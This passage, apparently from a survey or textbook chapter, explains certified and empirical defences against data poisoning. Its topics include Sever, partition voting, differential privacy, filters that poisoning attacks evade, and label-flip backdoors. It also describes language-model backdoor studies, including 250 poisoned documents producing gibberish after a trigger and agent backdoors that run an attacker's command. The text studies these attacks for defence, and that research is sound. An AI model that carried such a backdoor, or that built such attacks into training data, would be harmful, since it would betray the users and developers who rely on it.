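The framework can also give a tight certificate for label smoothing, but this requires estimating the vote shares from many trained models. The least-squares method avoids that estimation but gives a looser certificate. Rose and Oprea use no properties of the dataset or the learner, and they say the best balance between resampling and noise is still poorly understood.

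### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a randomised learner can depend on any one training example. Its original purpose is to stop a model from revealing personal data, but a learner that barely depends on any single example should also resist a few poisoned ones.

In its simplest form, the definition requires that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^a, where a smaller a means stronger privacy. Changing m examples one after another can therefore multiply it by at most e^(ma). Suppose that over the learner's randomness, the leading class has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05. In the worst case, the attack divides the first by e^(ma) and multiplies the second by the same factor, so the prediction is safe as long as

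m < ln(0.9/0.05)/(2a) = 1.45/a.

With a = 1, the certificate covers one changed example, and with a = 0.1 it covers 14. The allowed change in probability grows exponentially with m, so covering more changed examples requires much stronger privacy, which usually means adding more noise during training and losing accuracy.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning in 2019. According to Hong and colleagues, the certificate for CIFAR-10 is valid only if the attacker changes a single training example. As with denoising, differentially private training works better against known attacks than its certificate guarantees. In a test by Hong and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack from 65% to 4%, but also reduced accuracy from 92% to 76%.

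Later researchers have tightened the analysis. Liu and colleagues (2023) improved the calculation for groups of changed examples and also certified individual predictions. Saxena and colleagues (2026) developed certificates against backdoors using privacy profiles, the same hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea use.

Saxena and colleagues extend partition voting to attackers who can add a trigger. The defender trains one model on each partition as usual, then adds random noise to the test input before each model classifies it. If the attacker can reach r of N partitions and the noise limits the trigger's effect to a total variation of t, the overall bound is r/N + (1 − r/N)t. The defender trains the models once and can reuse them for every test input, whereas methods that randomise the training data usually need hundreds or thousands of models.

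The trigger still raises the required lead more than the replaced examples do. With 50 partitions and two replaced examples, the attacker can reach up to four partitions, and without a trigger a lead of just over 16 percentage points is enough. If the attacker can also move the test input by one standard deviation of the noise, t is 0.38 and the lead must exceed 86 points.

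## Whether clean data behave as the filters require

Sever's average-loss guarantee holds only if the clean data meet several conditions. A defender can rarely check these conditions, because that would require knowing which examples are clean. Partition voting avoids this problem because its certificate holds for any training set.

### A few directions with large variance

Sever's theorem requires the clean gradients to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues thought this was realistic for the datasets they tested, but acknowledged that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones, which means the gradients vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. In a spam filter, long messages might produce much larger gradients than short ones.

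In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, suppose the clean gradients still have a standard deviation of 1 in almost every direction, but 15 in one. The variance in that direction is 225, so σ² must be at least that large. An attacker places 1% of the examples at distance 100 in a different direction, which raises the variance there to about 100. The filter examines only the direction with the most variance, here the one with the large clean variance, and the outliers don't stand out along it. The mean score of 225 is also below the threshold of 12σ², or 2,700, so Sever stops without removing anything.

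The theorem still holds here, because the attack shifts the average gradient by 1.0 and the theorem allows a shift of σ√ε = 1.5, ignoring constant factors. But the guarantee is now too weak to rule out the attack the filter was meant to stop.

Setting σ = 1 instead would make the filter remove far too many clean examples. If the clean gradients are normally distributed, it would have to discard at least two thirds of the clean examples to bring the variance in the natural direction below 12. It would remove the outliers in the process, but the proof no longer applies once more than a third of the data have been removed. The tested version of Sever, which removes a fixed number of examples, would start by removing clean ones.

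If the defender knew how much clean gradients vary in each direction, they could rescale the gradients to have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the outliers would stand out again. However, they would have to estimate the original variances from contaminated data. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave a version of Sever that handles such data to future work.

The variance bound must also hold at every allowed parameter value. For least squares, no single σ works over a large region, so the regression result requires several runs. For a neural network, a defender can measure the gradients at the parameters that training reaches, but these measurements are weak evidence about the gradients at parameters that a different attack might have produced.

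### Unknown ε and σ, and too few examples

The defender must supply σ for the version of Sever that has the proof, and ε for the tested version.

Estimating σ from the training set is unsafe because the outliers inflate the estimate. A small trusted sample avoids the outliers but can also overestimate σ. If n gradients have d independent coordinates with variance 1, the sample's largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 1,000 trusted examples and 10,000 parameters, this is about 17, although the true variance is 1. A defender who used 17 for σ² would let an attacker shift the average gradient about four times as far.

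Common benchmarks also have fewer samples than the theorem requires. The next table gives the required sample size for the hinge loss, d log(d/ε)/ε, with ε = 1% and the constant factor omitted.

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Examples the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 784 | 13,007 | 0.9 million |
| Dogfish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2.5 million |
| Enron | 5,116 | 4,137 | 6.7 million |
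| IMDB | 89,527 | 25,000 | 143 million |

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so a smaller dataset may still meet the theorem's conditions. Sever worked fairly well on Enron with less than a thousandth of that number. But the theorem doesn't explain that success, so a defender with a dataset of this size has to rely on experiments.

### Rare groups that resemble an attack

Suppose 1% of a company's legitimate mail is in Finnish, and the spam filter handles it badly. These messages share words that appear nowhere else, so their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. If these gradients lie at distance 100 from the rest, they have the same effect on the variance as the outliers in the earlier example, and a filter that uses only the gradients cannot distinguish the Finnish messages from those outliers.

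To treat the Finnish messages as clean data, the defender therefore has to accept a σ² of about 100, which would also let the attack through. With a smaller σ, the filter removes the messages and the next model learns nothing from them. Sever never restores a removed example, so the messages would stay out even as the model's errors on Finnish mail grew.

A guarantee on average loss does little to rule out this harm. If the model misclassifies every Finnish message, its overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point, but the model is useless to people who write in Finnish.

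Removing unusual clean data can also help, as it apparently did with the natural outliers in the drug discovery data. Average test error cannot show whether a removed example was a measurement error or a member of a small group.

### Near-stationarity in a neural network

For a non-convex loss, Sever guarantees only an approximate critical point, which can be a useless model. One example is a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, all weights set to zero, and an output bias that matches the overall frequency of each class. This network gives the same answer for every input, but the gradient of its expected loss is zero because changing either layer's weights has no effect while the other layer's weights are zero.

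Ordinary training usually avoids such points, but an attacker might try to steer it towards a bad one. Steinhardt and colleagues say this is why their bound, described below, does not cover non-convex losses.

Even a low expected loss does not rule out a backdoor, because the clean distribution contains few or no inputs with the attacker's trigger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, showed that a backdoor can have little effect on ordinary accuracy, even in simple models. They added a small white square to 5% to 20% of the training images and relabelled them all as a single class. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest then assigned at least 96.7% of test images with the square to that class. On MNIST, accuracy on normal images never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points.

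### Measuring how much damage a filter allows

Steinhardt and colleagues avoid assumptions about gradient variance by calculating how much damage an attacker could do to a particular dataset. Their method applies to a defender who removes every point outside some allowed set, then trains with a convex loss. The attacker adds εn points to n clean ones. For any parameters θ, define

U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + ε × (largest loss at θ of any allowed point).

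Training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned points together, so that total cannot exceed the total at any θ, which is at most U(θ). Because losses are never negative, the clean points' share cannot exceed U(θ) either. Every θ therefore gives a valid bound on the clean training loss, and the defender can search for the lowest bound.

Suppose that at some θ the average clean loss is 0.03 and no allowed point has a loss above 0.2. If the attacker adds 30% poisoned data, the clean training loss is still at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of the clean examples are misclassified.

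The search for θ also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the attack, and updates the model to reduce the loss on that point and the clean data. If the filter does not depend on the poisoned data, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the number of points grows. A low bound is then good evidence that the dataset is safe, while a successful attack proves that the dataset is vulnerable.

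The result is only an approximate bound on test loss, because it also assumes that training loss tracks test loss and that removing clean outliers has little effect. The calculation requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a deployed model.

#### Why images did well and film reviews did not

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removes points too far from the centre of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class centres. They first assumed the defender knew the true centres. With 30% poisoned data, the upper bound on test error was 7% for MNIST 1/7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried pushed the actual test error above 4%.

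The same filter could not stop the IMDB attack mentioned earlier, which nearly doubled the error with 3% poisoned data. The two image datasets have well-separated classes, so a point that could do serious damage must lie outside the allowed set. In IMDB, the class centres are close together and each review has 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to sentiment. The irrelevant features enlarge the allowed set without moving the classes apart, so it can include many harmful points. If the filter admits points with a loss of 10, for example, 3% poisoned data can add 0.3 to the bound.

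In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poisoned data, MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish remained safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centres far enough to change which points the filter allowed, and the error rose from about 1% to 40% on MNIST 1/7 and 22% on Dogfish. Sever's proof covers this kind of interference, because its filter computes the average and the direction of greatest variance from contaminated data.

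### Attacks that pass common filters

The same three researchers then developed stronger attacks. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, tested five filters that remove points for different reasons:

- distance from the centre of their class;
- distance along the line between the class centres;
- high loss under a model trained on all the data;
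- poor fit to the main directions of variation in the inputs;
- distance from their nearest neighbours.

The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed 5% of the points in each class, so it removed more points in total than the attacker added, although an attacker who put most of the poison in the smaller class could exceed the 5% removed there. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so a defender who tested only those would have thought the filters worked.

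The new attacks succeeded because the attacker positioned the poisoned points as a group. Points close together make one another look normal, and the attacker chose positions within the filters' limits. Against a linear support vector machine, the best attack raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 8%. MNIST 1/7 was hardly affected, in line with the earlier bound.

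Poisoning 3% of the data can cause 21 percentage points of extra error because learners minimise a convex loss rather than the number of training errors, which is computationally hard to minimise. Koh and colleagues point out that if a learner minimised the number of errors directly, poison making up a fraction ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the clean training points, or about three points here. A convex loss can grow without limit, which gives a few badly fitted points far more influence.

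Koh and colleagues doubt that a more realistic model of normal data would solve the problem. For some common distributions, including high-dimensional Gaussians, an attacker can substantially shift the average using points that each look plausible. A filter therefore has to examine the combined effect of many points, as Sever does.

Stronger regularisation did not help either. With the filter based on distance from the class centre, it generally increased the error under attack, because the model became less able to fit the poisoned points without fitting clean ones worse. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that strong regularisation made predictions more resistant to flipped labels, so a setting that protects against label flipping may be a poor choice when the attacker can also choose inputs.

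### Tests of label auditing

In the tests by Koh and colleagues, attackers who could only flip labels did much less damage. Random errors also did fairly little damage when Khan and Abusaqer introduced them into the labels of training sets of 8,000 images. With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, and a random forest lost less than one. The support vector machine lost at most 6.6 points, on a dataset of clothing images. These figures come from a single random seed.

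Carefully chosen flips can still install a backdoor. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, a neural network classified 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only about three points.

Dey and Islam compared several ways of finding and deleting the flipped labels before training. SPECTRE, the defence that the FLIP paper recommends, takes features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, computes a robust estimate of each class's covariance, and looks for outliers. A prototype audit instead flags an image if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. The audit uses features from DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the CIFAR-10 labels, so it depends on trusted features.

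| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

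Only 1,500 labels were wrong in each attack. SPECTRE normally bases the number of deletions on the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender doesn't know, so Dey and Islam had it remove 20% of every class. On the truck attack, it caught 90% of the flipped labels but also deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images. The prototype audit caught the same share while deleting only 69 correctly labelled images.

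The choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. Dey and Islam applied the same nearest-neighbour check to three sets of features for the dog attack and measured how often it rated a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one. The rate was 55% with features from the poisoned network, which is close to guessing, 97% with features from DINOv2, and over 99% with features from the same type of network trained on correct labels. Training on flipped labels had made the mislabelled images resemble members of their new class in the poisoned network's features. A defender who uses such features to check whether data are well behaved may therefore miss the poison.

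A higher detection score did not always lead to a safer model. By the measure above, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than the prototype audit on the dog attack (0.959 compared with 0.951). But after each method had deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the prototype audit. The measure averages over the whole ranking, but protection depends on the few per cent of images ranked most suspicious.

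The prototype audit was also easy to evade. When the attacker chose flips to keep the audit's scores low, the audit caught only 1.4% of them at a fixed false-alarm rate. All of these results come from one attack on one image dataset.

### Which defences this evidence counts against

The five filters that Koh and colleagues defeated all assume that poisoned points look unusual by a particular measure. An attacker who knows the measure can violate that assumption. Sever's conditions instead concern the clean data, from which the attacker can remove points but which the attacker cannot otherwise change. A better attack therefore cannot disprove Sever's theorem, although it can show that the bound is too loose to be useful or that the conditions did not hold.

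Koh and colleagues accept this distinction. They call provable security under a well-defined threat model "the gold standard" and suggest trying to attack Sever. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever against the new attacks on Enron, where it outperformed the other filters, and they tuned their regression attack against Sever itself. But in both cases they only varied the settings of an attack designed to get past other filters. The proof also does not cover the version they tested. The experiments therefore do not show how well Sever would withstand an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

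Defenders can reply that even a filter without a proof limits what an attacker can do. In Dey and Islam's tests, flips chosen to evade an audit produced a much weaker backdoor. In the dog attack, its success rate was 24% or less after auditing, compared with 95% for the unrestricted attack with no defence. Deleting the flagged images accounted for only four or five percentage points of the difference. But the attacker had not fully re-optimised the attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

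The attackers in the study by Koh and colleagues also had unusually good information, including the clean training set, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender trained with a different loss or stopped after one pass through the data, the loss-based filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not. Koh and colleagues still think it is right to assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

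Trusted data would help with several of these problems, since a defender could use them to estimate σ or to check whether an unusual group is genuine. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without making the defender reject legitimate examples that differ from the trusted ones. A defender with a large enough trusted set could train on that alone.

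## How much corruption any defence can survive

No defence can succeed if two different clean distributions can produce the same training data after an attack. The learner then cannot tell which distribution is real, and an answer that suits one is wrong for the other. This limit applies to every algorithm, however much computation it uses.

### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose a defender wants to estimate the mean of clean data and knows only that their variance is at most σ². Two of the possible distributions are:

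- P, which always gives 0, so its mean is 0.
- Q, which gives σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its mean is σ√ε, and its variance is just below σ².

Suppose every value is 0 under distribution P, while under Q a fraction ε of values are σ/√ε and the rest are 0. If the truth is P, an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the examples can set them all to σ/√ε, making the data look exactly like untouched data from Q. The two means differ by σ√ε, so any estimate is at least σ√ε/2 away from one of them. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the rare value is 10, the means differ by 0.1, and an error of at least 0.05 is unavoidable in one of the two cases. Collecting more data does not help, because both cases produce the same expected frequencies in a sample of any size.

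The attacker here does not need to inspect the clean sample or delete anything, so the limit holds even in Huber's weaker model. As with the Finnish messages, no one can tell from the data alone whether a small, distant group is genuine or planted.

The limit on estimating a mean also applies to learning. Choosing w to minimise the average of ½(w − x)² gives the mean of x, so an error of 0.05 in the mean produces an excess loss of 0.00125, which is of order σ²ε. For a convex loss with no curvature, such as −wx with w between −R and R, a shifted version of the same example gives an unavoidable excess loss of σR√ε/2. Sever's bounds for convex and strongly convex losses grow with ε at the same rates, so only the constants can improve under Sever's assumptions.

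### Assumptions that allow a smaller error

The example works because a variance bound allows 1% of clean values to lie ten standard deviations from the mean. Stronger assumptions rule this out. If the average fourth power of the clean values is at most 1, a value that occurs with probability ε can be no larger than ε^(−¼), and it moves the mean by at most ε^¾. The same bound on the k-th moment limits the shift to ε^(1−1/k), which approaches ε as k grows.

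| What the defender knows about clean data | Difference in means the attacker can hide | Unavoidable error at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.05 |
| Average fourth power at most 1 | ε^¾ | 0.016 |
| Normal distribution with variance 1 | About 2.5ε | 0.013 |
| All values between 0 and 1 | ε | 0.005 |

Simple estimators get within a constant factor of the last two limits in one dimension. The median does this for normally distributed data. The ordinary average does it for values between 0 and 1, because replacing 1% of the values moves the average by at most 0.01.

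A defender who relies on a stronger assumption has to be right about it. If the data actually follow Q but the defender assumes they are normal, a filter will discard the genuine values of 10 and the estimate will be wrong by 0.1 even without an attacker.

If half the data may be corrupt, the defender can't reliably estimate the centre of the clean data, even knowing the exact shape of its distribution. Suppose the clean data are normal with variance 1, and the defender sees half the data centred on 0 and half on 1,000. Either half could be the clean one, so any single estimate may be wrong by at least 500, and the attacker could make the error much larger by moving the corrupt half further away. The defender must then produce a list of candidate answers or use some trusted examples, as in the work of Charikar and colleagues.

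### The lethal dose conjecture

These limits concern averages. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for single predictions, which relates the amount of poison a defence can tolerate to the amount of clean data the task requires.

For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can reliably predict its label. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by changing on the order of N/n examples on average. If n is 500 and N is 100,000, that is on the order of 200 examples. The intuition is that if more than one example in n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain poison.

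Wang and colleagues support this with two theorems about distinguishing distributions. If the total variation distance between two distributions is δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make N examples from one indistinguishable from N examples from the other by changing δN of them on average. For P and Q above, δ equals ε. If ε is 1%, a learner needs about 100 clean examples before it can expect to see a non-zero value, and an attacker needs to change 1% of the data.

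#### A case with a proof

In one task for which they prove the conjecture, the inputs fall into k equally common groups, each with its own label. The learner can already group the inputs and only has to match each group to its label. To exclude learners that ignore their data, the proof requires that swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps them in the learner's predictions.

To label a group, the learner needs an example from it or examples from all the other groups, so the number of examples n must be of order k, the number of groups. With 100 groups, a learner needs at least 80 clean examples to be right 90% of the time.

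The attack takes three steps:

1. Find a wrong label that the learner gives to the test input with a probability of at most 1/k. One must exist if the right label has a probability above 1/k, because the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Swap that label with the right one throughout the training set. This changes about 2N/k labels.
3. By the swapping rule, the learner now gives the right label only as often as it used to give the wrong one, which is no better than guessing.

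With 50,000 training examples and 100 groups, the attacker changes about 1,000 labels. A simple defence gets within a factor of about four of this limit. It predicts the most common label among the 500 examples in the test input's group, so the attacker has to flip about 250 labels to change the prediction.

#### What it implies for partition voting

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. A defender who divides N examples into N/n partitions gives each base classifier n examples, just enough to be reliable. The lead in the vote and the certified radius are then both proportional to N/n. The way to strengthen the certificate is therefore to use a base learner that needs less data.

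Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a published set of image transformations that add variety to the training data. The improved base classifiers matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. This allowed more partitions, which roughly doubled the tolerated attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

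Augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, since the improved classifiers also trained for three to five times as many passes with different settings, and the results have no error bars. The experiment also tests only half of the conjecture. It confirms that a learner that needs less data gives larger certificates, which follows from counting votes, but it cannot show that no other defence would do better.

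#### Where the conjecture may be too pessimistic

For normally distributed classes, Wang and colleagues prove that n is at least of order k/Δ and that changing about ΔN/k examples is enough for the attacker, where Δ measures how clearly the test input belongs to one class. These proofs leave a gap when two classes are almost equally close. The true n is then much larger than k/Δ, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

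Suppose there are two classes in one dimension, and the test input is closer to one centre than to the other by 0.025 standard deviations. Choosing the right class 84% of the time takes about 6,400 clean examples, so with a million training examples, N/n is about 156. But a classifier that compares the distances to the two class medians would fail only after an attacker replaced about 5,000 examples. As the classes get closer, N/n falls with the square of the difference in distances, while the median classifier's tolerance falls only in proportion to it, so the two cannot stay within a constant factor of each other. The conjecture as stated therefore appears to fail for such inputs. Partition voting may still be near-optimal there, but showing this would require a different proof.

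Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise other objections in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They point out that n is usually unknown and hard to determine, so a defender can seldom calculate a number from the conjecture. They also argue that the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of attackers who only insert examples and want to raise the overall error rate.

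Their experiments on undefended linear support vector machines ranked the datasets in the same order as the attacks by Koh and colleagues. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose by less than four percentage points on MNIST ones and sevens, by about nine on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. A dataset with low error before the attack could still be vulnerable. When they removed the Enron messages closest to the decision boundary, the attack still raised the error by over 30 points.

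### One poisoned training set for all predictions

Under the lethal dose conjecture, as with certified accuracy, the attacker can poison the training set differently for each test input. Causing many wrong predictions with a single poisoned training set is much harder.

The task with 100 groups shows how large the difference can be. At 1,000 label flips, certified accuracy is zero, because an attacker can change any single prediction they choose. But if the learner predicts the most common label in each group, the attacker needs about 250 flips per group, so 1,000 flips can change the predictions for only four groups and leave the other 96% of predictions intact.

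A collective certificate is a proof that no single attack of a given size can change more than a stated number of predictions on a fixed list of test inputs. Suppose five classifiers vote on five inputs, each vote is 3–2, and each classifier is on the winning side for exactly three of the inputs. A pointwise certificate covers none of the five predictions against one changed training example, because switching one winning vote reverses the result. But one changed example affects only one classifier, which can reverse at most three results, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least two predictions stay the same.

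Finding the worst single attack is harder than checking the inputs one by one. When every vote is this close, the attacker has to choose r classifiers so that at least one of them voted for the winner on as many inputs as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so larger cases usually need an approximate bound, which is still valid if it overestimates the damage.

The benefit depends on how much the attacks on different inputs overlap. It was large for the linked items that Sabanayagam and colleagues certified and small for the single changed image that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

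Like an average-loss guarantee, a collective certificate does not identify which predictions will survive. It also covers only the inputs on the list.

### Fractions or counts

A guarantee can limit the attacker to a fraction of the data or to a number of examples. The choice makes little difference for one dataset, but it matters when datasets grow.

A fraction is the natural unit for an attacker whose contribution grows with the dataset, such as a contractor who labels 1% of every batch or a network of fake accounts that submits 1% of all reviews. A count is better for an attacker whose capacity is fixed, such as someone who can publish 250 web pages. If the training set grows from 100,000 to 10 million pages, those 250 pages fall from 0.25% to 0.0025% of the data.

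More data helps partition voting against an attacker who inserts a fixed number of examples, but not against one who inserts a fixed fraction of the dataset. To certify a prediction against r insertions, the defender needs at least 2r partitions. If r is fixed at 250, that means at least 500 partitions, and each can grow with the dataset. If r is 0.1% of the data, the number of partitions must grow too, so each can contain at most 500 examples, however large the dataset becomes.

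The √ε limit and, for a fixed n, the lethal dose conjecture also suggest that an attacker who can poison only a fixed number of examples becomes weaker as the dataset grows. Experiments on language models have found an important exception.

### The study of 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double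 the usual amount of text.

The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a genuine text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total. They judged success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 already means visibly worse text.

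The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction needed fell about twentyfold while the number stayed roughly the same. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could still vary somewhat with model size.

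Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, although the researchers warn that other formulas might fit nearly as well.

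The number does not change with the amount of clean data, but it depends heavily on how the model is trained. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

#### How far the result extends

The gibberish attack is simple, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full safety training that commercial models receive. They simulated it on a small scale by fine-tuning models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

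Later fine-tuning studies broadly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the larger model was easier to poison. Five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 25% on one with 1.5 billion.

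A harder attack during initial training needed far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, then gave them clean instruction and safety training. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if it worked in at least one of 32 attempts.

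With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, the highest rate in four runs was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the same type of trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains this last set of results, but each figure comes from a single run. Together, the results show that the number of documents needed depends on the behaviour, but not whether that number stays constant for complex behaviours.

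#### Why clean data do not dilute a backdoor

The constant number is less surprising given what the clean data contain. In the task with 100 groups, doubling the dataset doubles the number of correctly labelled examples in each group, so an attacker has to flip twice as many labels. A trigger phrase that never occurs in normal text has no clean examples however large the dataset is, so the attacker only has to overcome the model's general tendency to continue text normally.

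This also makes the result compatible with the lethal dose conjecture. Learning the right behaviour on a triggered input directly may take more clean examples than any real dataset contains, in which case N/n does not grow in the usual way. Souly and colleagues offer the complementary explanation that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution.

The poisoned fraction still matters for overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity scaled as ε^a, where ε is the poisoned fraction. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

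They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, a should normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. They attribute other exponents to the heavy tails of language data, in which rare examples hold much of the information. In a simplified regression model whose tails are governed by a number q, the excess loss grows as ε^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful, the square of the ε^(1−1/q) limit on means derived earlier. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the excess loss grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). With q = 4 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the formulas give 0.001 for plentiful data and 0.046 for proportional growth, so a model with little data for its size is much more sensitive to poison.

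#### What this means for the two guarantees

An average-loss guarantee offers almost no protection against a backdoor of this kind, even though the corrupted fraction is tiny. When 0.00016% of the data is corrupted, √ε is about 0.0013, so a bound of order σ√ε would be excellent, but it would not cover inputs that contain the trigger. Sever's variance test would also be unlikely to detect the backdoor. If that share of the training set were poisoned, the poisoned examples' gradients would have to lie more than 2,600 standard deviations from the rest before the variance along their direction exceeded the threshold of 12σ².

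A pointwise certificate can cover an input that contains a trigger, because the defender can compute it for any input. It proves that the poison did not change the model's output on that input. To cover the attack in the study, the certified radius must be at least 250 inserted documents, but the median radius for partition voting on CIFAR-10 was nine insertions or deletions. A collective certificate would help only if its list of test inputs included some with the trigger, which the defender usually does not know.

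The near-constant number of poisoned documents does help certificates in one respect, because the certified radius a defender needs barely grows with the dataset. A defender who split the study's largest dataset, which had 260 billion tokens, among 500 models could train each on about 520 million tokens. If the dataset grew tenfold and the attacker still had only 250 documents, each model would get ten times as much text for the same certified radius.

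## Accuracy, computation and large language models

Some approaches mainly require much more computation, such as training 500 models for a guarantee that covers 250 poisoned documents. Others reduce accuracy or limit the defender to a simpler model.

### Where the costs fall

| Approach | Training | Work for each test input | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sever | Several rounds of ordinary training, each followed by a search for the direction of greatest variance | One run of the model | Needs a gradient for every training example |
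| Label smoothing with least squares | One linear fit | One weight for each training label | Linear classifier on trusted features |
| Smoothing by sampling | Up to 10,000 models in published experiments | One run of every model | Certificates have a small chance of error |
| Partition voting | k models, each on 1/k of the data | One run of every model | Each model sees little data |
| ScaLabelCert | One kernel machine | Similarity to every training example | Exact only for the kernel machine |

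Sever requires little computation for a model with a few thousand parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the matrix of gradients would have 700 trillion entries. The defender could avoid storing it by using the power method, which starts with a random direction and improves it by repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix. But each step would require recomputing all the gradients, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training. Twenty steps in each of four rounds would add about 80 passes, whereas fine-tuning often takes only a few.

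Least squares takes very little computation, but its accuracy depends mostly on how good the features are. Kernel methods can learn more complicated functions, but kernel regression on the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet would need 1.6 trillion pairwise similarities.

Partition voting trains k models, each on 1/k of the data, so training takes about as long as training one model of the same design on all of it. Prediction takes more computation, because every prediction requires running all k models. White-box certificates can reduce this computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used them to get larger certificates on CIFAR-10 with a hundredth as many models.

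### Partition voting on ImageNet

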